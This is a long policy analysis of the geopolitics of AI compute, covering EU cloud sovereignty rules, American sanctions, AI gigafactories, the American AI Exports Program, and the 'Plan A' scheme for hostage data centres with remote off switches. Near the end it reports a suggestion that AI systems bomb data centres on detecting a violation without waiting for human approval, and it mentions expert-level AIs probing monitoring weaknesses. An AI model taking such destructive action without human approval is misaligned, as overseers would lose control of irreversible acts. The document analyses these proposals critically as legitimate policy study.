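For years this was mainly a privacy dispute. It became a question of national security after President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, in February 2025. The sanctions followed the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

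Microsoft disputes part of this story, saying that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The two versions are mostly compatible, because Khan could lose his account while the court kept its contract. It is unclear from Microsoft's statement who actually disconnected him. That hardly matters to a European ministry, because either way an American sanctions order led to an official in The Hague losing his email.

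Sanctions are a different danger from the CLOUD Act, under which American courts can demand data held abroad. A sanctions order can make it illegal for an American company to serve a customer at all. A wider cut-off from American services began to seem less far-fetched in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on Denmark and several other European countries over Greenland.

*American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that fears of American "kill switches" may be overblown but says reassurance from Washington won't be enough. A general cut-off looks very unlikely, since it would destroy one of the American cloud industry's best markets. Pressure on one official, agency or small country is easier to imagine because it would do that industry far less harm.

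### What a "sovereign cloud" changes

Cloud companies sell quite different things under the name "sovereign cloud". Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. The service has its own German companies and staff living in the EU, and Amazon says it could keep running if it were cut off from the rest of Amazon's network. That would help in an outage or a sudden dispute. But Amazon still owns it, so an American court can put pressure on the parent company.

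In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's software in French data centres. An American order to Google would have much less direct effect there, because Google doesn't hold the customers' data, but Google could still have to stop sending software updates. A fully European provider such as OVHcloud avoids most of this dependence, though it would still buy American AI chips. Canada's orders to OVHcloud also show that a company headquartered in Europe can still face orders from foreign courts.

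The Commission published its proposal on 3 June 2026 partly to sort out these claims. It defines four levels of assurance. The main requirements in the table come from the Commission's text and from two law firms' summaries, Mondaq's *Cloud Computing, AI and EU Cloud Control* and Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026):

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has a legal base in the EU and keeps all data there; it can certify itself |
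| 2 | An independent audit, conditions on staff and limits on using data to train AI |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, unless the Commission has recognised the owner's home country |
| 4 | EU control without exceptions, a high-grade security certificate and control of all the software |

Public bodies would have to buy services that meet at least level 1. Each member state would decide which activities are important enough to public order to need a higher level. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, expects the large American companies' existing services to fit the first two levels. According to ICLE, a critic of the proposal, the Commission estimates that about 10 percent of public-sector uses would need the highest levels. ICLE expects that share to grow. If the estimate is right, most government business would remain open to American firms.

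Level 3 could cause a dispute with Washington. The Commission may recognise a foreign country only if, among other things, its data protection is adequate and it can't force cloud providers to degrade or disrupt a service. The United States would struggle to meet either condition. Its data agreement with the EU covers only companies that sign up to it, and the Khan case suggests that American sanctions can disrupt a service.

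Keeping data within national borders also carries risks. CNAS points out that the UAE's data-residency rules limited the use of backups abroad when Iran struck Amazon's data centres there. The EU can reduce this problem by spreading copies across its 27 member states, but only if copies are consistently kept at separate sites. In 2021, a fire at OVHcloud's data centre in Strasbourg destroyed the data of thousands of customers.

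### Gigafactories without a grid

The EU's largest attempt to build its own compute is a plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000. All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips. If these used as much power per chip as the racks G42 bought for Abu Dhabi, they would draw about 1.1 gigawatts, slightly more than the 1 gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE alone.

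The Commission opened the call on 30 July 2026 with a headline figure of €30 billion. About €20 billion of this should come from private investors, and the EU and its member states would split the rest:

| Source | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| EU, four smaller sites | €0.4 billion | €1.6 billion |
| EU, three larger sites | €0.6 billion | €2.4 billion |
| Member states, at least matching the EU | €1 billion | €4 billion |

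The EU has committed its €1 billion for the first phase, but the other €4 billion depends on a budget for the years after 2027 that it hasn't adopted yet. Even if the member states match the first €1 billion, the secure public money comes to about 7 percent of the headline figure. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU promises to buy computing time once a site is running, worth up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, but it won't pay for construction.

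Bidders therefore need other large customers. The tender lets hyperscalers fill that role and exempts the services they run from some of the sovereignty conditions. Open Future argues that the companies best able to make the sites profitable are those whose dominance the plan should reduce. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips will also be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

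The first deadline for AI gigafactory bids was 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids. Bidders for such large contracts rarely submit weeks early, so the lack of bids was weak evidence of low interest. On 5 November the organisers extended the deadline for the four smaller sites again, to 4 February 2027, because member states needed more time to finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The December deadline still applied to the larger sites.

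EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) expects the winners to start operating within 18 months of their selection in early 2027. Grid queues of up to seven years in Germany and ten in the Netherlands make this very hard in both countries. A Dutch project that joined a ten-year queue today would get power in late 2036, when a competitor that replaces its chips every four years would be on its third set. In practice the timetable favours places that already have a grid connection, such as old industrial sites, and countries with spare power. The Netherlands was not among the 18 states that had signed the joint purchasing agreement when the call opened.

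The proposed cloud law also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. It would require member states to designate zones with faster permits, and a separate package on electricity grids would let them favour projects that are ready to build over those that applied first. Removing speculative projects from the queue may help quite a lot, but it won't add power lines, and applicants who are moved back will probably object.

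### Who could sign for Europe?

No single European authority controls everything that an agreement on compute might cover:

| Subject | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Exports of ASML's machines | The Dutch government, within an EU regulation |
| Tariffs and most other trade policy | The EU |
| Market rules for cloud services and AI models | Parliament and the member states' ministers, on a Commission proposal |
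| Military and intelligence computing | Each member state |

Export controls show how EU and national powers overlap. An EU regulation sets a common list of sensitive goods, but national governments issue the licences and can add goods on security grounds. The Netherlands used this power to control DUV machines that weren't on the common list. Under the EU treaties, national security remains "the sole responsibility" of each member state. The Commission based its cloud proposal on its powers over the internal market and industrial competitiveness. Those powers wouldn't let it open a Dutch military data centre to Chinese inspectors.

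If the United States and China needed only a promise about lithography machines, they could get it fastest from the Dutch government, which made its 2023 arrangement with the United States and Japan without waiting for the rest of the EU. But the Netherlands can't promise anything about data centres in Germany or France, and if it acted alone, it would face the anger of any power that disliked the terms. After the Nexperia dispute, it might well prefer to act with the other 26 member states.

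A treaty with the whole EU would cover more compute but take much longer. The Commission would normally negotiate with a mandate from the member states. If the treaty also covered national powers, all 27 would usually have to ratify it. In 2016 Wallonia, a Belgian region with about 3.6 million people, delayed the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada, and several national parliaments still hadn't ratified it nine years later. A treaty mainly about foreign and security policy would need unanimity among the governments from the start.

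Nuclear inspections offer a more encouraging precedent. In 1973 Euratom, the European nuclear community, and its members without nuclear weapons signed a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. European and international inspectors then shared the work. A similar arrangement for data centres would let the Commission handle the civilian sites while each government kept control of its military ones, though the other side might suspect that the most important chips were at the military sites.

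Europe also has limited means of insisting on a seat at the talks. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) judges that Europe's main strategic levers give it limited influence. ASML is the best of these levers, but withholding its chipmaking machines from the United States or Taiwan would hurt the company and invite retaliation from the United States, which defends Europe.

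The Commission's position may improve if Parliament and the member states pass the cloud law. Under the EU treaties, only the EU can conclude an international agreement that would affect its common rules. The more EU law covers data centres, the harder it becomes for a member state to sign a compute agreement on its own.

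## What do the cloud companies want?

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle want to choose their own sites, get export licences on a predictable schedule, and sell to foreign governments without bearing the risks of war or sanctions. The newer AI cloud firms, such as Nscale and the American company CoreWeave, want much the same but could survive far less disruption. CoreWeave got 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft and borrows against its chips and contracts, so losing one customer could threaten the company.

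### What they asked Washington for

Oracle attacked the AI Diffusion Rule ten days before the Biden administration published it. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Oracle's executive vice president, Glueck (2025), objected that the government had not consulted the industry and would impose new terms on existing data centres. He wrote that power and bandwidth decide where a data centre goes. To get broad approval to build abroad, a company would also have had to meet a security standard that was written for the US government's own sensitive data and that most commercial sites don't meet.

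Glueck did accept some controls. He wanted the government to identify the sites large enough to train the most advanced models, find out who controlled them and who their customers were, and regulate only those sites. He argued that nobody could hide such sites, because they use so much power.

Microsoft took a milder position. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, it asked the new administration to drop the caps and the second tier of countries but keep the security standards and the restrictions on how customers use AI. GeekWire lists Switzerland, Poland, India and the UAE among the countries where Microsoft said the rule would limit building.

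The industry analysts Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) summed up the difference in the headline of *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* as "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears". Part of the reason is that the rule let a company place no more than 7 percent of its chips in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips could have put 70,000 in each country, which would have needed about 130 megawatts if they drew as much power as the ones G42 bought. A company with 200,000 chips could have put only 14,000 in each, needing about 26 megawatts. The largest companies could therefore still have built a big campus in Malaysia, while a smaller rival could not.

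### What they promise foreign customers

Microsoft has promised to go to court if anyone orders it to suspend its European cloud operations. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. In 2025 Microsoft set up a board of European nationals for its European cloud operations and promised to increase its European data-centre capacity by 40 percent by 2027, according to *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, a survey by the law firm A&O Shearman.

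Microsoft's promise to sue offers limited protection. The company would have to obey a sanctions order during the case unless a judge suspended the order, and American courts usually defer to the president on foreign policy. The backup code is more useful because a partner could use it to keep services running for a while, though the partner would need its own engineers to fix security holes.

Amazon's conduct after the Iranian strikes shows the limits of such commitments. It had left customers to arrange their own backups in other regions, and it couldn't restore data that existed only in the worst-hit zones. AWS's standard customer agreement also excuses it from liability for failures caused by war or government orders. A government that buys cloud services on those terms bears most of the political risk, though a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

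The companies also want protection from conflicting laws. A&O Shearman counts more than 100 countries with rules that keep certain data within their borders, which encourages companies to build smaller national sites even when a few large ones would be cheaper. A proposed EU reform would ban components from "high-risk suppliers" in important facilities, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Operators and their tenants now negotiate in detail over who pays when the law changes.

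### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It asks groups of companies, called consortia, to offer foreign buyers a complete "full-stack" package. International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires five layers:

1. Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
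2. Systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. Security for the models and systems
5. Applications for particular uses, such as health care or defence

An American company must lead each consortium. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from or be controlled by a "country of concern", such as China. A Malaysian project in the program therefore couldn't use a Chinese-owned installer. A foreign company can provide most of the hardware or the AI models only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its home country.

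At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should be American, but the Commerce Department can approve packages that fall short. It may need to, since the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and most of their memory comes from South Korea.

American diplomats offer foreign buyers a "menu" of the approved packages. The companies may also get faster export-licence reviews and referrals for federal financing, and they can ask for insurance against political risks. The program doesn't guarantee them a licence, a loan or a customer.

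Companies submitted 78 applications to what is now called the American SI Exports Program by the 30 June 2026 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, about two months later than its timetable implied. Nineteen companies lead them, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that a second route would open on 30 November for companies pursuing a single deal, and that these companies would not need to offer all five layers.

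Federal money gives Washington little leverage over the largest cloud companies. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the two likely lenders' combined funding at about $305 billion over six years, or roughly $51 billion a year. That has to cover energy, transport and everything else they finance. Those cloud companies expect to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026, nearly thirteen times the lenders' annual funding.

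Licences give Washington a much stronger hold, because no company can avoid them by spending more. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement with Qatar's government to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars of American chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Any company that wants to install those chips in Qatar depends on this deal between the two governments. Commerce has been helping the industry win some foreign customers while making it harder to serve others. On the day it named the 33 consortia, it also released the rule restricting the rental of computing power to Chinese companies.

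IFP recommends that the program favour American-run cloud services over chip sales, at least in countries that are not close allies. A cloud company can check who its customers are, record how much computing they use and cut them off, whereas a chip seller loses control when the hardware leaves the country. IFP also likes the "stickiness" of cloud services, which link the companies' revenue to customers' long-term dependence on American infrastructure. IFP acknowledges that buyers fear this dependence.

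The companies' cooperation has commercial limits too. IFP cites the one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled, as a warning against building more than customers need. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the program for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The first list does little to ease their concern, since Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce already sell worldwide.

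### Could cloud companies enforce AI rules?

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving companies that provide computing power a role like the one banks have in fighting money laundering. Besides protecting their customers' models from theft, the providers would keep records of large customers, verify what those customers say about their work, and cut off any that break the rules. These duties could apply widely outside the United States, where Richardson and colleagues estimate that American companies operate about 48 percent of data-centre investment.

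The proposal depends on what a provider can see:

| Information | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bills: type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training or inference | Yes, but the job probably runs slower |
| Activity inside each chip and its memory | A closer estimate of both | Yes, at a similar cost |
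| Code, training data and model | What the customer is building | Providers normally can't see it |

Bills alone can rule out most customers. Suppose a government wants to know about every training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a 2023 American order that President Trump later revoked. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. Even if the chips never paused, the customer would need this many:

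10²⁶ ÷ (989 trillion × 7.8 million) ≈ 13,000 chips

A provider can therefore ignore anyone renting fewer than 13,000 H100s for 90 days, or half that number if the customer could train with 8-bit numbers. These figures assume the chips run at full capacity, but real training runs use only part of it. If they use 34 percent, as Heim and colleagues assume, the customer would need about 38,000 chips. Heim and colleagues estimate 60,000, which looks too high given the chip's published speed.

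Telling training apart from other work is harder. Researchers trained software on data from more than 3,000 jobs, and 95 percent of the time it correctly identified which of ten model designs a job was using. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate could be too high. If only 10 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were training runs it had to report, it would wrongly flag about 50 of the others.

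A provider can't normally tell which data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a required safety test. A customer can also split a training run among several providers so that none sees a total above the threshold. To catch this, providers would have to share information about their customers, which many customers would dislike.

Some providers also have reason to overlook violations. Google trains its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such ties create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection. This is an even bigger problem for a treaty, because neither China nor the United States has much reason to trust reports from the other's companies, such as Microsoft's on OpenAI or Alibaba's on itself.

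Host states and customers also object that a foreign government could use records kept to enforce AI rules to learn what a company or ministry is working on. Heim and colleagues note that the United States used its surveillance law to order Microsoft to give access to more than 42,000 accounts, and that a 2017 Chinese law requires Chinese companies to assist the country's intelligence work. They suggest that a provider could report to the customer's own government, which would then share an agreed part of the information. They also propose setting up an international standards body, modelled on the one against money laundering, and selling advanced chips only to countries that join the scheme.

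Confidential computing could help with the privacy problem, but it also hides from the provider some information an inspector might want. CNAS reports that at least two American cloud companies sell it in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa, at a premium some customers can't afford. In principle, a customer could use the same hardware to prove one fact, such as the result of a safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues say these methods still need testing under real conditions.

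### What would they accept under a treaty?

Inspections are probably the easiest part for the large companies to accept. Oracle has said that governments should know who controls and uses the biggest sites, and Microsoft wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule's security standards. The companies would be much more likely to resist if inspectors could see model weights or customers' files.

The American chemical industry faced a similar choice in the 1990s over the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private plants. The industry supported the treaty. It had helped negotiators write the rules on trade secrets, and it feared losing up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, because members restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members. The US law implementing the treaty also lets companies sue the government for harm the inspectors cause.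 A treaty on compute could offer similar protections, but a leaked model could be worth far more to a rival power than a leaked chemical process.

A cap on computing power that stopped companies from adding chips would divide the industry. If demand kept rising, companies that already had chips could charge more for them. The five hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI compute, might tolerate such a cap if it applied to all their competitors, even though Oracle and Microsoft opposed caps in 2025. Nvidia would lose sales, and CoreWeave and Nscale would lose the growth that their lenders expect. All of these companies would oppose a cap that forced owners to switch off chips they already had.

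Relocation would be the most expensive demand. At the Carnegie paper's rates, a company moving a 100-megawatt site with new chips would lose about $570 million during a three-month move. If the site cost $3 billion to build, in line with Stargate UAE, the company would also leave behind buildings and power equipment worth $600 million to $900 million. The total loss would be $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion, or ten times as much for a gigawatt site. This assumes that a finished building with power is already available abroad. If the company had to build one first while the chips sat idle, it could lose nearly half of their four-year working life. It would object much less to a treaty that applied only to sites it hadn't started building.

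The companies would have some legal grounds to demand payment. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so a company that had to surrender its chips would have a strong claim. Courts are much less likely to order payment for a rule that only limits where a company may send its chips or how long it may run them.

Governments can also trade away companies' claims against other states. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Iran that ended American companies' lawsuits against that country and sent their claims to a tribunal in The Hague. If a host state closed an American data centre to carry out a treaty, the company might bring a claim against the host under an investment agreement. The host would therefore want the treaty to specify whether Washington, Beijing or both would pay any compensation.

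Compensation for war damage would need separate terms. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, but the US International Development Finance Corporation, one of the two federal lenders, sells insurance against conflict and expropriation. A company would have a weak case for free cover if it had chosen a risky location for its own profit, but a much better one if two governments had told it to put its chips there.

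## Would rivals be safer if their data centres stood in third countries?

Rivals would probably not be much safer if their data centres stood in third countries. If the United States and China each put data centres where the other could destroy them, both would have more to lose from small violations of an agreement. This would do far less to deter an all-out attempt to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), because success could be worth more than any number of data centres. The countries hosting the sites would also take on much of the danger.

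The best-known proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Plan A is a year-by-year scenario that the group calls a recommendation to governments, not a prediction. In it, the two powers agree to hold back the most dangerous AI research, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

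### How the scheme would work

Companies would keep building data centres under the deal, and this creates the problem that the foreign sites are meant to solve. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, calculates from the scenario's figures that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A's authors estimate that each tenfold increase would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, by a factor of about five. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold ones:

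By 2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times faster

By 2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster

An intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. If the deal collapsed, the race that followed could therefore be more dangerous than the one the deal had postponed. Plan A's remedy is to make the new data centres easy to destroy, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

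Kokotajlo explains the mechanism in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. With some details from Davidson and from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, it goes like this:

1. The United States and China declare their AI chips and let each other inspect the sites that hold them. The authors think they could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander's account of the plan.
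2. American companies build their new data centres in Mongolia, which borders China. Chinese companies build theirs in Canada, which borders the United States.
3. The chips at each site keep working only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government.
4. If the deal breaks down, each government can stop sending the messages. It can also take over the rival's sites by force, in which case Kokotajlo expects the people inside to destroy the chips first.
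5. Both countries are left with roughly the compute they had before the deal.

A remote switch or troops in the server hall might be enough alone, but Kokotajlo recommends using both, because politicians may suspect that somebody could hack the switch, and troops are harder to fool. His plan puts the sites abroad so that an attack on one would not look like an attack on the owner's homeland. If China had to fire missiles at data centres in northern Virginia, he says, a world war could easily follow.

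Control over the two sets of sites would look roughly like this:

| | American sites in Mongolia | Chinese sites in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | American companies, perhaps with a Mongolian share | Chinese companies, perhaps with a Canadian share |
| Regulator of the AI work | United States | China |
| Monitors | China, and anyone who reads the published research logs | United States, and anyone who reads the logs |
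| Guard | Probably Mongolia | Probably Canada |
| Remote off switch | China | United States |
| Physical power to destroy | China, Mongolia and the site's own staff | United States, Canada and the site's own staff |

The entries for guards are an inference. Kokotajlo puts the owner's people inside the building, and Davidson proposes that the owner have no military presence near the host country, in case the owner's troops defend the site while the owner cheats. That leaves the host's own police and army to guard the site. The monitoring covers AI research, while customers' conversations with AI models would stay private.

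Hosting data centres would give a country the means to destroy them. Kokotajlo regards this as a huge concession to the host and expects complicated negotiations over who else should be able to destroy what. Davidson points out that the scheme gets harder with a third AI power. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near the United States and the rest near China, the United States could no longer stop a European project without China's help.

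### The authors' own odds

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports their range as 3 to 15 percent. The two ranges may date from different times, since Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

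Friedman also reports the authors' estimate that the agreement has roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be a little over 6 percent a year, or 23 percent over the four years that a set of chips typically lasts. Alexander mentions discouraging precedents, such as the Iran nuclear deal, which survived barely two years.

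Not every breakdown would destroy the chips. But in the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, a less than 1 percent annual risk of losing a site was enough to cancel the UAE's advantage over the United States. No company would choose to build in Mongolia on these terms. Its home government would have to order it to build there and promise to cover the loss.

### From sabotage to hostages

Plan A borrows from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. They argued that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the bid, first by covert cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They think the AI powers already live under this threat. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, explains the reasoning that great powers will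 fear for their survival if a rival alone builds a system that surpasses people in every strategically important field, and so will use force to prevent it. Wildeford is sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

Iran's attacks on Amazon's Gulf sites showed that a state at war will bomb data centres, but they provide little evidence about whether the threat of bombing can hold back anyone's research.

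MAIM needs no treaty, because each state attacks the other's data centres wherever they are. Plan A would have the two powers deliberately expose their data centres in advance, making them hostages. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described the nuclear balance as a modern version of the ancient exchange of hostages, with each side's cities guaranteeing its good behaviour. Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in 1983, arguing that a firm can make its promises believable by placing something it values within its partner's reach.

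Williamson saw that the partner might prefer to keep the hostage. A good hostage is therefore one that its owner values highly and its holder hardly values at all. He gave the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one of them away as a hostage. The king should send the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

AI chips fail this test badly, since China wants American chips enough to support a large smuggling trade. Combining Plan A's two safeguards could even make the problem worse. If the chips in Mongolia need only a message from Beijing, Chinese troops who captured them intact could keep them running. A better design would require messages from both governments, so that captured chips would be useless to either one. The plan could then rely less on the staff, who might be unable or unwilling to wreck tens of thousands of chips before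 the soldiers arrived.

### What the hostages could deter

Suppose each side has 10 gigawatts of new data centres abroad. At Stargate UAE's announced price of about $30 billion a gigawatt, each has $300 billion exposed. A government that cheats and gets away with it keeps whatever it gains. If its rival notices in time and destroys the sites, it gains nothing and loses the $300 billion. The hostages deter cheating as long as:

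chance of destruction × $300 billion > chance of getting away with it × gain from cheating

The chance of destruction is the chance that the rival notices in time multiplied by the chance that it then acts. The table assumes a 90 percent chance that the rival notices in time and a 5 percent chance each year of a convincing false alarm, to which leaders respond as they would to a real alarm.

| Chance that the rival acts on an alarm | Largest gain from cheating that the hostages deter | Chance that a false alarm destroys the sites within ten years |
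|---|---|---|
| 100% (automatic) | $2.7 trillion | 40% |
| 90% | $1.3 trillion | 37% |
| 50% | $250 billion | 22% |
| 10% | $30 billion | 5% |

The probabilities are made up, but the trade-off would exist with any others. A government that is readier to act deters more cheating but is also more likely to destroy the sites by mistake.

Holding data centres hostage works fairly well against ordinary cheating. If a company could gain $100 billion by secretly training a better model, a rival could deter it by acting on half of its alarms. An attempt to build superintelligence is much harder to deter. Kokotajlo values the automation of the whole economy at about $40 trillion a year. A government that expected even one year of that income would be deterred only if the chance of destruction exceeded 99 percent.

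The rival also has to act before the cheating succeeds. Plan A therefore proposes publishing research logs continuously, so that rival companies and foreign governments can spot a dangerous experiment almost at once. Kokotajlo thinks this would work much better than monthly visits by auditors, who could miss things or be fooled.

Davidson doubts that the monitoring would be reliable enough against a government determined to defeat it, especially one with millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses. A government that cheated could also copy its model weights and research out of the data centre before its rival destroyed the site. It would lose the chips but keep its lead in the race to rebuild. In the model above, a government caught cheating gains nothing, which is too optimistic if it can get the weights out first.

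Hostage data centres offer even less protection against a secret data centre that the rival never suspects. Plan A gives such a project less than a 10 percent chance of success in its scenario, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might sign the deal simply to slow America down, and run a secret project as a bonus. On that view, China would gain even if the project failed. But China would still risk losing its Canadian sites if the United States found out, so the objection is strongest when those sites are few and new.

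### Would a government carry out the threat?

Davidson's strongest objection is that Plan A reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from attacking each other, but under Plan A the government that has to fear retaliation is the one punishing a cheat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American sites in Mongolia in response, the United States would have nothing left there to lose and could switch off the Chinese sites in Canada. Knowing this, China might choose not to punish the cheating.

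China would do better to act only if:

chance that the cheating ends in disaster × cost of the disaster > value of its own exposed sites

If a disaster would cost China $30 trillion, about a year of American economic output, and it has $300 billion at stake in the sites, it should act once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 percent. But Plan A expects AI to transform the economy, which would make the sites far more valuable. If losing them would cost China $15 trillion, it should act only when the chance of disaster exceeds 50 percent. The threat would therefore become less credible as the agreement succeeded.

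Davidson argues that the losses would be even greater, because the rival would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots. If these survived, the cheat could use them to quickly build new data centres. By then, the factories and robots could make up most of the physical economy.

Mutual destruction would also leave China further behind. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent. But some chips stay in protected "cold storage", and the United States holds 80 percent of these and China 8 percent, the same shares of compute they had before the deal. If only these chips survived, China's compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. Davidson expects this to make Beijing even less willing to enforce the deal.

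Kokotajlo replies that destroying the data centres ought to be very expensive, so that governments would threaten it only to prevent something worse than a ruined economy, and not over a tariff. He accepts that the deal could fail in the way Davidson fears. A new American president might believe that companies had found a safe path to superintelligence, and other countries might be too unsure of the danger to destroy their own sites along with America's. The United States would then go ahead despite their threats. Kokotajlo argues that this would still be better than having no deal, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks and the rivals would have judged them tolerable.

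That is a good defence of the delay and the transparency, but a much weaker defence of the hostages. They would have failed to stop what they were meant to stop, and the extra compute would make the explosion faster.

Davidson suggests, as a possible fix, having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. In the table, replacing leaders who act half the time with automatic destruction makes the threat about eleven times as strong and nearly doubles the risk from false alarms. The table understates the added risk, though, because a person might recognise some false alarms that a program would not.

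Davidson leans towards a simpler approach, at least to begin with. Governments would stop the construction of new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then broke down, nobody would have a huge stock of new chips to race with. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative" and says he would be very happy with it. He prefers Plan A's approach because data centres can be destroyed but nobody can uninvent a better algorithm, and because extra compute would let companies use safer but less efficient kinds of AI. Under Davidson's approach, there would be no new data centres to put in Mongolia or Canada.

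### When exposure invites an attack

Friedman thinks deliberately vulnerable data centres could cause the conflict they are meant to prevent, because they could encourage pre-emptive attacks, seizure, sabotage or hasty destruction during a false alarm. He contrasts them with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, and warns that the owners of exposed sites would face pressure to use them before they lost them.

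Schelling's distinction between threats to what a country values and threats to its ability to hit back helps to show when this is right. Vulnerable cities can make both sides cautious, but a country with vulnerable missiles may fire them before it loses them. Data centres used for ordinary business are more like cities. Neither side could protect its own data centres by acting first, because if China switched off the American sites in Mongolia, the United States could still withhold the messages that keep the Chinese sites running.

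Striking first becomes attractive when it would save something. Suppose a government that waits and is attacked loses all of its $300 billion, but one that strikes first can save a share of it, perhaps because it has secretly disabled the remote switch or has troops ready to hold the sites. It should strike if:

chance that the rival is about to strike > 1 − share saved by striking first

A government that could save none of its sites by striking first would have no reason to do so, however much it feared an attack. One that could save half of them should strike if it thought an attack was more likely than not. If it could save 80 percent, believing there was a 20 percent chance of attack would be enough. Each side would also know that the other was making the same calculation, so suspicion alone could set off an attack.

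The danger is greatest when the exposed chips are about to produce a decisive advantage. A government close to superintelligence could rush to finish before its rival reacted, which is the "use it or lose it" pressure Friedman describes. His objection therefore applies more to data centres that do frontier research than to those that serve customers.

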